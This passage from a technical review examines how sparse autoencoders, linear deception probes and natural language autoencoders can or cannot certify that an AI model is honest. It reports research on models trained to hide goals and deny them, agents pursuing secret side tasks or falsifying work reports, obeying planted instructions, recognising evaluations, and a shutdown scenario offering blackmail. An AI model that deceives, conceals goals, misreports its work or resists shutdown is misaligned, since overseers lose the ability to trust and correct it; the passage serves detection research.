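| Explained variance | How well the SAE rebuilds activations | 0.85 | 0.79 (soft-frozen decoder) |
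| Interpretability | How well labels predict when features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 (soft-frozen decoder) |
| Sparse probing | How well a single feature detects a concept such as sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 (frozen decoder) |
| Causal editing | Whether changing features can move Paris to Japan in the model's answers without changing the language spoken there | 0.72 | 0.73 (soft-frozen decoder) |

If a dictionary of random directions scores almost as well as a trained one, a high score is weak evidence that training found the model's own concepts. This can happen in sparse probing, which picks the feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews. Among 73,728 features, some will do this fairly well by chance, so the score depends on the size of the dictionary as well as its quality.

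However, none of the three handicapped versions matched the trained SAE on everything, and the best of them differs from row to row. In repeated runs on two models, the trained SAEs scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its directions can still learn a good deal. A direction that starts at right angles to a concept and turns 37 degrees towards it reaches a cosine similarity of 0.6. When the researchers allowed a turn of only 18 degrees, which limits the similarity to about 0.3, the editing score was still 0.68. With fully frozen directions, it fell to about 0.55. Training the directions clearly helps with editing, but most of the score does not require it.

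Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three handicapped versions alongside it and report the gap on each test. An auditor could reasonably ask for the same comparison before accepting a dictionary as evidence.

### Whether a second dictionary has the same features

Two SAEs trained on the same model and data can learn mostly different features, which suggests that SAEs do not discover a fixed set of concepts. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its closest counterpart had a similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. The pairs shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was four times as large.

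Some features that appear in only one run are not noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.87, but the second SAE had no similar feature. Adding runs reduces the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still appeared in none of the others.

The features an SAE finds also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million from the same source. Reconstruction was close to the reference early on, but under the same strict matching rule, a BatchTopK dictionary for Gemma-2-2B shared only 2% of its features with the reference at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and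 29% at 50 million. An older design that uses the *λ* penalty did better, rising from 28% to 47%. Features that matched only moderately could have completely different labels. For example, the closest match for a feature for medical words, especially about cancer, was a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average, although their dictionaries were smaller and their matching rule was looser. Most features appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group appeared in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to be rarer and to respond to surface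 patterns such as word fragments.

The unstable features also occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, but each SAE divided it differently. This is possible because the same activation can have more than one exact description. For example, (1, 1) could be the sum of a feature along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), or a single feature along the diagonal. We cannot tell from the activation alone which one the network uses. Barez and colleagues note that such ambiguity is probably unavoidable in large language models, because their features overlap so much.

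On this account, an SAE is less likely to miss a common and influential concept altogether. The account gives less assurance about rare concepts, because the damage from removing a feature was again averaged over ordinary text. Removing a feature that matters only in the few cases where an agent conceals a mistake would have almost no effect on that average.

### Practical tests

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using SAEs to detect when a user wants help with something harmful, a task that matters to companies. The prompts included jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request or pressure the model to comply, and harmless look-alikes, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. The final test used kinds of jailbreak and look-alike absent from the training data.

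A detector based on one SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it worked on prompts like those in training but did clearly worse on new kinds of prompts. A linear probe trained on the full activations was nearly perfect on both kinds of prompts. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, and it too did significantly worse on the new prompts. The SAE had therefore discarded information about harmful intent that the model contained. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combined many smaller ones. Or the SAE may have failed to learn the concept. Either way, an auditor who searched the dictionary for "harmful intent" would have underestimated what the activations contain.

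After these and similar results elsewhere, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar conclusion. Their SAEs sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard classifiers did not consistently improve results. The two studies share two authors, so they are not fully independent.

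### The case for dictionaries as a source of leads

In a reply to the DeepMind team, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers, so the comparison with probes reveals little about SAEs. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but it does not explain why the reconstructions lost relevant information. Marks treats SAEs as a tool that groups activations and loosely connects the groups to mechanisms in the model, so in his view an incomplete dictionary can still be useful.

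Features have led researchers to real causes. Using SAE features, the DeepMind team noticed that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a detector could have learned to detect brackets instead of harm. Kantamneni and colleagues cite earlier work in which features helped researchers find and remove a bias in a classifier. Features also helped in an auditing exercise, in which Marks took part, where teams had to find an objective that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

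Simpler methods later did well on several of these tasks. Searching the training data by meaning worked in the auditing exercise, and deleting gendered words reduced the classifier's bias. These results weaken the case for paying to train an SAE, but they do not show that its leads are wrong. Search also requires the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

Evidence that a feature causes a behaviour is stronger when researchers test it on the model. Barez and colleagues recommend checking that switching the feature off removes the behaviour, that switching it on produces the behaviour, and that the change affects little else. If a finding passes these checks, it no longer depends on the dictionary being complete or on another training run producing the same feature.

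Newer designs may also miss fewer features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw promise in Matryoshka SAEs, but these were among the three designs that recovered under 10% of the known features in the later synthetic test. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and kept the most stable ones, which made the dictionary steadier without worsening reconstruction. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) constrains the SAE's weights during training to make its features more consistent.

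Barez and colleagues describe a more radical approach, which retrains the language model together with its SAE and keeps the feature directions nearly at right angles. Each activation then has only one description in terms of features. But the resulting dictionary describes the retrained model, so the evidence applies only if the developer releases that model.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, from the same team as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, warns that better reconstruction alone may be a poor guide to performance on useful tasks, even for the newer SAE designs.

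### What a missing feature means

Suppose an auditor searches a coding agent's dictionary for a feature that represents "the tests failed, but the report will claim they passed", and finds none. The agent may lack the concept, but there are other possible explanations. The concept may have been too rare in the SAE's training text, spread over several features, or present only in a different layer. Training the SAE with another random seed might have produced the feature. The feature could also be in the dictionary but never activate. According to Barez and colleagues, 10% to 50% of features in a badly tuned SAE never do.

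A feature can also miss some of the cases it appears to cover, a problem known as absorption. For example, a feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has absorbed part of the general feature's direction. Similarly, a general "deception" feature could fail to activate on a kind of deception that has its own feature. If the general feature doesn't activate on a given report, that is therefore only weak evidence that the report is honest.

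The auditor cannot give an error rate for the search, because measuring how many concepts a dictionary misses would require a list of the concepts in the model. Training more dictionaries would help, but the nine runs by Paulo and Belrose don't show when to stop. An active "deception" feature, by contrast, is a good reason to read the report and the logs, even if the label later proves wrong.

### Image and video generators

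Researchers train SAEs on image generators in much the same way. *CASL* (2026) takes activations from one fixed denoising step and treats each position in the network's internal grid as a separate example. Each position then has its own feature values, so researchers can see where in the picture a feature is active.

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a few-step image generator. Turning single features on or off during generation changed the images in interpretable ways, which is evidence that the features affect the output. The researchers also found that different blocks of the network specialise. Such results can show where in the network and the image a concept takes effect, but only if the concept has a feature.

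Most generators take many steps, and their activations change as the noise disappears, so a dictionary from one step may not suit another. *TIDE* (2025) and *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) adapt SAEs to the whole sequence of steps. For video, *EraseSAE* (2026) replaces the usual encoder with one that preserves the arrangement of activations in space and time. It describes itself as the first work to use SAEs in text-to-video diffusion models.

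*EraseSAE* addresses concept erasure, which means stopping a generator from producing, for example, a particular person's likeness. An SAE-based method identifies the features for the unwanted concept and suppresses them. If the concept no longer appears in test pictures, the supplier can put a statistical bound on how often it would appear for similar prompts.

A low bound does not show that the concept is gone. If the method only suppresses features while the model runs, anyone who can run the model without the suppression gets the concept back, because the weights are unchanged. The dictionary may also have missed other features for the same concept, which an unusual prompt could activate even with the suppression in place. Results for language models suggest that such erasure is also fragile. Of the eight kinds of test that Ghosh and colleagues ran, removing knowledge by suppressing features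 depended most on how the SAE was set up. A supplier should therefore describe the concept as suppressed under stated conditions, not as removed.

A feature dictionary could at most support the statement that none of the features researchers had linked to deception became active on a stated set of reports. This is weaker than the claim that a model "does not knowingly give false reports about its own work".

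## Probes: detection with a measurable error rate

A deception probe gives each answer a score, so researchers can check the scores against labelled examples and count the hits and false alarms. An auditor who searches a feature dictionary for signs of deception cannot say how often the search misses. Of the interpretability methods that work on large language models, probes therefore come closest to a conventional statistical certificate. However, the measured error rates are accurate only if the labels are, and they often change when the lies differ from those in the test.

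### Training a probe and setting its threshold

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, use a common recipe. They present a model with simple factual statements, such as one about the size of the blue whale, as if the model had written them. Each statement appears once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers record the activations at one layer and leave out the last five tokens, so that the probe cannot rely on whether the finished statement is true. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* such that the score

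*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

is high after the deceptive instruction and low after the honest one. Here *h* is the activation, averaged over the remaining tokens. Such a probe is called linear because it only multiplies and adds. It costs almost nothing to run, since the model computes the activations anyway.

The operator chooses a threshold, and the probe flags every answer that scores above it. Researchers often set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of a model's answers to ordinary, harmless requests. The hit rate is the share of deceptive answers that the probe flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest answers that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

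Most studies report a single figure that covers all thresholds, the AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A probe with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to score honest answers higher than deceptive ones.

### What a bound on the errors assumes

Suppose a probe flags 90 of 100 labelled lies. If those lies are independent random draws, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 82% to 95%. For false alarms, Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, describes how to choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee. The operator scores *m* independent honest cases and uses one of the highest scores as the threshold. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most *α* with confidence 1 − *δ*, the operator needs at least

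*m* ≥ log *δ* / log(1 − *α*)

honest cases. At 95% confidence, that is 59 cases for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%, by the same arithmetic as for tests with no failures. With fewer cases, no threshold qualifies. The guarantee does not cover hits, and an alarm that never goes off would satisfy it.

Conformal prediction offers a related guarantee with fewer examples. As *ConformalGuard* (2026) sets out, the operator compares a new answer *x* with *n* honest examples and computes

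*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of honest examples that score at least as high as *x*) / (*n* + 1).

Raising the alarm whenever *p* is at most 1% keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1%, and 99 honest examples are enough. But this limit holds only on average over the sets of examples the operator might have drawn, whereas Gao's holds with 95% confidence for the threshold actually chosen. Other conformal methods return a set of possible labels. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), the set contains the correct label with at least a chosen probability. A set with several labels means the classification is uncertain, and an empty one means the input is too unusual to classify, so an operator could send both kinds of input to a person. Calibration doesn't make the probe better at telling lies from honest answers, because it only picks the threshold.

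All these guarantees require correct labels, new cases from the same distribution as the calibration cases, and the same model, because further training can change the activations. New cases often come from a different distribution. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) applied conformal thresholds to probes that judge whether a model's answer is correct, and tested them across different tasks. The probes accepted an average of 25% of the wrong answers, still above the target, and also rejected many correct ones.

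Gao found a similar problem with an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The agent read tool results that contained planted instructions, and a probe predicted whether the agent would obey them. Thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% on the test cases. For the main probe, Gao calculated that an excess this large would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution.

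The supplier also has to say what counts as one case. If a probe with a 5% false-alarm rate per check checks an agent ten times during a task, and its errors are independent, an honest agent has a 40% chance of setting off at least one alarm. With 20 checks, the chance is 64%. In practice, errors are rarely independent, so the operator has to measure the false-alarm rate per task directly.

### When one answer in 10,000 is deceptive

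Even a probe with accurately measured error rates can be wrong in nearly all its alarms. Let *π* be the share of answers that are deceptive, *t* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

*tπ* / (*tπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers include 100 deceptive ones. A probe that catches 90% of deceptive answers and falsely flags 1% of honest ones would flag 90 of those 100, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 honest answers. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, about 0.9%, would be correct. If one answer in 100 were deceptive, about 48% of the same probe's alarms would be correct.

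The probe is still useful as a filter. A reviewer who reads the flagged answers will find 90 of the 100 deceptive ones, while a random sample of the same size would contain about one. But the reviewer has to read about 112 flagged answers for each deceptive one, and may well start to dismiss the alarms. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 honest answers. Certifying that rate at 95% confidence would require testing the probe on about 33,000 independent honest answers, even if none of them set off the alarm.

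A second detector could check the flagged answers. If it had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, about 45% of the answers flagged by both would be deceptive. But two probes on the same activations would probably share many mistakes, so the second detector should use different evidence, such as the agent's logs.

Nobody knows what share *π* of a deployed model's answers is deceptive, but the probe can give an upper bound. If it catches at least 90% of deceptive answers, it flags at least 0.9*π* of all answers. In the example it flags 1.009%, so at most about 1.1% of answers can be deceptive. The true share is 0.01%, more than a hundred times smaller. To estimate it more closely, the operator would have to subtract the false alarms, and an error of 0.01 percentage points in the false-alarm rate would be as large as the true share itself.

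### High scores and few detections

A probe can have a high AUROC and still catch too few lies to be useful at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose a probe scores 10% of honest answers higher than every lie, and scores every lie higher than the other 90%. Its AUROC is 0.90, but at a threshold that allows 5% false alarms, it catches no lies.

Something close to this happens in practice. Besides the agent, Gao tested probes that identify high-stakes requests and probes that predict whether a model will refuse. *AgentDecept* (2026) looked for falsified reports by an agent based on Google's Gemini by running the agent's transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and using its activations. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on cases where Llama 3.3 70B denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it had shown that it knew.

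| What the probe should detect | Source | AUROC | False alarms allowed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Gao | 0.945 | 5% | 50% |
| Coming refusals | Gao | 0.934 | 5% | 72% |
| Obeying planted instructions | Gao | 0.922 | 5% | 0 of 38 |
| Falsified agent reports | *AgentDecept* | 0.979 | 2% | 57% |
| Falsified agent reports | *AgentDecept* | 0.979 | 1% | 19% |
| False denials of knowledge | Al Zami and colleagues | 0.936 | 1% | 0 of 139 |

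The threshold also contributed to the last result. It came from answers to ordinary requests, and a probe can rank the answers within one dataset well but score them all below a threshold taken from another. Setting the threshold on honest answers from the same dataset did not solve the problem. When Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors this way, none caught half the lies on any of their four models at a 1% false alarm rate.

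Probes can still beat the alternatives. On the high-stakes requests, a monitor that used only the text caught 38%. The figures are also sensitive to small mistakes in calibration. An influential 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false alarm rate. *Did you lie?* repeated the work, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it. A customer should therefore ask for the hit rate at a threshold the supplier fixed before the test.

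### Lies unlike the training examples

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the factual statements, the tokens and the layer. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the differences in performance. Across ten collections of honest and deceptive answers, the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best all-round probe, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. Probes trained and tested on the same collection scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore nearly always contained a usable signal, but probes trained on other data often missed it.

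Some probes targeted a particular kind of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. Picking the best of these for each collection raised the average to 0.797. This figure is inflated because the researchers picked the probes by their test results. However, the best probe on one half of a collection was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the benefit of matching probes to collections is partly real. The researchers recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it. This advice suits a supplier of coding agents, whose customers care mainly about false reports of finished work.

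The standard probe may partly detect something other than lying. It flagged harmless fiction and, in one test, a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results that suggest a similar problem. Its probes were nearly perfect on data like their training data, and most did almost as well on a new set in which honest and deceptive cases had identical answers and differed only in the instructions. When the answers themselves differed, the best AUROC was 0.706. A probe that recognises an instruction to lie could produce this pattern. Such a probe could miss a deployed agent that misreports its work without being told to.

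*Did you lie?*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared lies that a prompt asks for with lies that a model has learned in training. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion weights, detectors tended to do better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. The researchers also trained 13 models to hide something, such as their belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. The median balanced accuracy of three detectors fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65 on these models, where 0.5 is chance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly. Two of the detectors were probes, and the third used the probabilities the model gave to its answers. The researchers conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, although they may contribute to a wider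 audit.

More training data and larger probes have since improved the results. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled FIBS, a set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half containing a knowing falsehood, and trained probes on nine models. Some of the probes were small networks that combine information from many tokens and layers. The researchers tested the probes on agents that had a legitimate task and a secret instruction to also do something else. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best AUROCs were 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the best monitors that read only the agent's actions. The advantage was larger at a 1% false-alarm rate. On the biggest Qwen model, the share of steps flagged after the agent had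 begun its secret task was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for the best probe than for a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3.

The probes also did well on eight models with a hidden goal, most of which came from *Did you lie?* The AUROC for detecting false denials of the goal was above 0.90 for five of the models and between 0.63 and 0.83 for the others. Much of the earlier failure therefore seems to have come from the probes and their training data. But comparing the model's probabilities for a confession and a denial worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the best-documented probe. Access to the activations therefore added little here.

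These results are not yet a certificate. The researchers set each agent threshold on harmless steps from the test itself, so the 1% false-alarm rate may not hold for new tasks. That rate is also per step, so an honest agent that takes 50 steps would set off at least one false alarm 39% of the time if the errors were independent. The results can also depend on the test conditions. One model had learned to promote a fictional company to business customers and to deny doing so. The probe flagged 94% of these denials, with 2% false alarms, when the prompt described the user as a business customer. It flagged only 2% of them when the prompt described a free user, for whom the model behaved normally, so an auditor who tested only as a free user would have missed the problem.

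### Probes that learn the wrong thing

A probe that passes every test on honest answers can still get the truth backwards when the model lies. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows this with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model has to report it truthfully to an ally and give a rival the opposite value. After training with rewards, one version of Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals every time. Jayabahu trained a probe to read the true bit from conversations with allies and tested it on conversations with rivals. At the last layer, its AUROC was 0.006, meaning it ranked the rival conversations almost perfectly backwards.

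Such a result could suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it. But in conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so the labels cannot determine which of the two the probe learns. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals, the two are opposites, and for any one probe trained on allies,

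AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the required answer = 1.

A probe that scores 0.006 on the truth therefore scores 0.994 on the answer the model is supposed to give. A probe that Jayabahu trained on both kinds of conversation predicted the true bit from the same test activations with an AUROC of 1.000. This second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement.

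In another test, with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes both classified every held-out conversation with an ally correctly. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. A supplier who validates a truth probe only on honest answers could not tell which kind they have. Training and testing on labelled lies would reveal the difference, but a developer may have no such examples from a model that nobody has caught lying. The game is much simpler than a real report. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains the below-chance results of other studies, such as the AUROC of 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues found on one collection of lies told under pressure.

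Wording can also cause a probe to make errors. One detector that Al Zami and colleagues built flagged 88% of the lies about hazardous knowledge. Nearly all those lies were denials such as "I do not know the answer", and the detector also flagged 95% of the honest denials. Its overall accuracy looked good only because most honest answers in the test were not denials.

To remove this clue, the researchers compared lies and honest answers that used exactly the same sentence. They also built a detector from the difference between questions the model could answer and questions nobody could. It reached an AUROC of 0.793 on Llama, where 97.5% of random directions scored below 0.733. It also worked on Mistral, barely worked on Qwen, and did not work on Gemma, for which there were only 34 lies. This is evidence that activations can differ between lies and honest answers even when the wording is identical,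 but the signal is too weak to support an alarm.

### Labelling lies and labelling intent

Every error rate above depends on someone's judgment of which answers were deceptive. Smith and colleagues give examples of how hard it is to label intent. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played a guard who lies to the president about a security breach, it added descriptions of its own posture and expression, as a novelist would. When asked who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher. In another test, Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong answer to a question about making a virus more dangerous, then told the user the error was deliberate. A dataset could label both replies as deception, although neither model may have been trying to mislead anyone.

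Researchers sometimes label a model's answers as deceptive or honest by checking whether its written reasoning states a plan to deceive. This works when the model writes down its plan, but a deceptive answer without a written plan gets mislabeled as honest. If the probe flags that answer, researchers count a correct detection as a false positive.

False statements are easier to label than intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate, from a comparison with Claude Fable 5's labels, that 0.74% of the FIBS labels are wrong. That error rate is small for training, but it limits what a test can certify. If 0.74% of the "honest" examples were really lies and a perfect probe flagged them all, its measured false-alarm rate would be 0.74%. A test with such labels could not confirm the false-alarm rate of 1 in 11,000 that the probe in the base-rate example would need for half its alarms to be correct.

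When nothing in the transcript contradicts a false statement, calling it a lie requires evidence that the model believes otherwise. *Did you lie?* examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them believed anything different from what they said. One was supposed to believe that the user was female, but in new situations it assumed a male user 23% of the time. If such a model has no contrary belief, a probe that doesn't flag its statement as a lie is correct, but the benchmark counts a miss. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can test probes only on lies that some other method can reveal.

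A supplier of coding agents can label reports true or false by checking them against the logs, without determining what the agent believed, but the certificate would then cover all false reports, including honest mistakes.

### From detecting an error to correcting it

Human oversight requires that someone can prevent or repair an error after being warned about it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowledge found inside a model can be used to correct what it writes. Of their 400 medical cases, 144 contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 65 of these hazards (45%) in its written answers. A linear probe on the same model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

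The researchers then tried four ways of using internal information to correct the missed hazards. They tested the first on Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through a layer of labelled medical concepts, and the others on Qwen.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing labelled concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Setting sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
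| Patching activations, strongest setting | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a direction that separates detected from missed hazards, strongest setting | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing randomly chosen concepts had about the same effect as changing the relevant ones. The most successful method left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected, and at a standard strength it lost as many correct detections as it gained.

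The gap between the model's knowledge and its output is probably smaller than the 53 percentage points that Basu and colleagues report. They subtract the model's 45% hit rate from the probe's 98.2% AUROC, but the two numbers measure different things. They also counted a hazard as recognised only if the answer contained certain keywords, and a better count raised the model's hit rate to 73%. The origin of the cases may also have helped the probe. A physician had invented 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that could only tell invented cases from real messages would still detect hazards with an AUROC of about 0.83.

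The interventions could also have been better. The researchers trained their sparse autoencoder on only about 63,000 tokens, and about 1,455 of its features were active at a time, so its failure is little evidence about better dictionaries. They did not test training the model to use what it represents. The study therefore shows that a good probe is no evidence that correction is possible, but it does not prove that correction is impossible. Jayabahu found the same gap between detection and correction in the secret-bit game. In the Gemma model, the true bit could be read perfectly from one direction, but adding that direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

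A supplier who claims that people can oversee a model because its internal states are readable has to show both that a probe will alert someone and that the alert will lead to a correction. Error rates can support the first claim. To support the second, the supplier has to test the whole procedure, including how many alarms reviewers receive, how often they recognise a real one and whether they can still stop the action. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as an independent monitor that refers cases to a person. This is more realistic than editing activations, and it works best where errors are common. Hazards made up 6% of the real patient messages, and at that rate a probe that caught 90% of hazards and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages would be right in about 85% of its alarms.

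For the claim that a model "does not knowingly give false reports about its own work", a probe could at most set an upper limit on the share of reports that contain a knowing falsehood. That limit is 1.1% in the base-rate example, and it holds only if the probe catches such falsehoods in deployment as often as it did in labelled tests.

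## Descriptions of a model's thoughts in ordinary language

An activation verbaliser does not need the labelled examples that a probe does, and anyone can read the sentences it writes. But those sentences can be fluent and still false, and the score that researchers use to train the best-known verbalisers does not measure their accuracy. Models also describe themselves in the reasoning they write before answering, and those descriptions are just as hard to check.

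### Training on reconstruction

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a method developed at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation *h* in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description *z*. The reconstructor reads only *z* and tries to rebuild *h*. Training adjusts both models to minimise

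*L* = E‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's output and E is the average over many activations and the descriptions the verbaliser might write for them. The verbaliser learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to a good reconstruction.

The quality score is explained variance, as it is for sparse autoencoders. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so a description of at most 500 tokens preserves most of the variation in the activations.

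The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. A description scores well if it helps the reconstructor, whether it states what the activation represents, quotes the text that produced it or uses a private code. The descriptions are readable mainly because both halves of the NLA first trained on summaries of text snippets written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was prompted to say what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. This is also partly why the descriptions sound like reports of thoughts.

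In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves that no reconstruction score can certify what a reader learns from the descriptions. Suppose a verbaliser wrote "passed" for activations that represented a failed test and "failed" for those that represented a passed one, and the reconstructor swapped the words back before rebuilding the activation. The reconstruction scores would stay the same, but human readers would be misled about the test result.

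Tests have found little sign of such a code. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them or translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï gave the descriptions to a reconstructor from a different NLA. It did as well as the original reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B, but the original did better in some tests for Gemma-3-12B, which suggests that the original pair had developed some private conventions.

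A more ordinary way for a description to score well without explaining anything is to quote the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built an NLA for Qwen3-8B that reads 12 consecutive activations, and its descriptions repeated an average of 11 consecutive tokens word for word. A reconstructor that received the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description explained 0.64 of the variance. That is within the range of the Claude NLAs, though scores for different models are not strictly comparable.

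Better reconstruction can also make the descriptions less useful. In the same study, every test score improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions revealed less about how the model had solved a maths problem or when a book was written.

### Which statements tend to be true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into separate claims and checked them against the text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and further training barely changed this. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. In one example, a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

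The researchers described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text, and claims that recurred across positions were more often true. However, neighbouring activations share much of their content, so mistakes can recur too.

They also deleted single claims from a description and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, but the results for individual claims were so noisy that reconstruction is only a weak check on any one claim.

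All these tests check statements about the input, which anyone can compare with the text, but there is nothing similar to check a statement such as "the model suspects a test" against. Denamganaï cites an evaluation that found a contradicted claim in nearly every description and concluded that the uncheckable claims also deserve little trust. That is a sensible default, but the two kinds of claim could differ in reliability. An activation may not store a name from ten sentences earlier, but it probably carries information about what the model will write next.

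Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a reward at the end of training. Claude Opus 4.8 checked each description against the text and its likely continuations, rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones. It did neither for claims about the model's inner state, because it could not check them, so the extra training gives little direct reason to trust those claims more. When the researchers applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

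### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. It matters because the model may then behave better than it would in deployment. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle will shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail in one transcript, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

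To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then graded the descriptions. If any of the 50 showed awareness of being evaluated, the researchers counted the whole transcript as showing it. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97%.

Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers changed conditions that should make it more or less likely to suspect a test, and checked whether the measure followed:

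- They compared transcripts from 16 evaluations with transcripts of real use.
- They added a "testing" direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it. The direction was the difference between the activations for a prompt that said the model was being tested and those for a matching prompt that did not.
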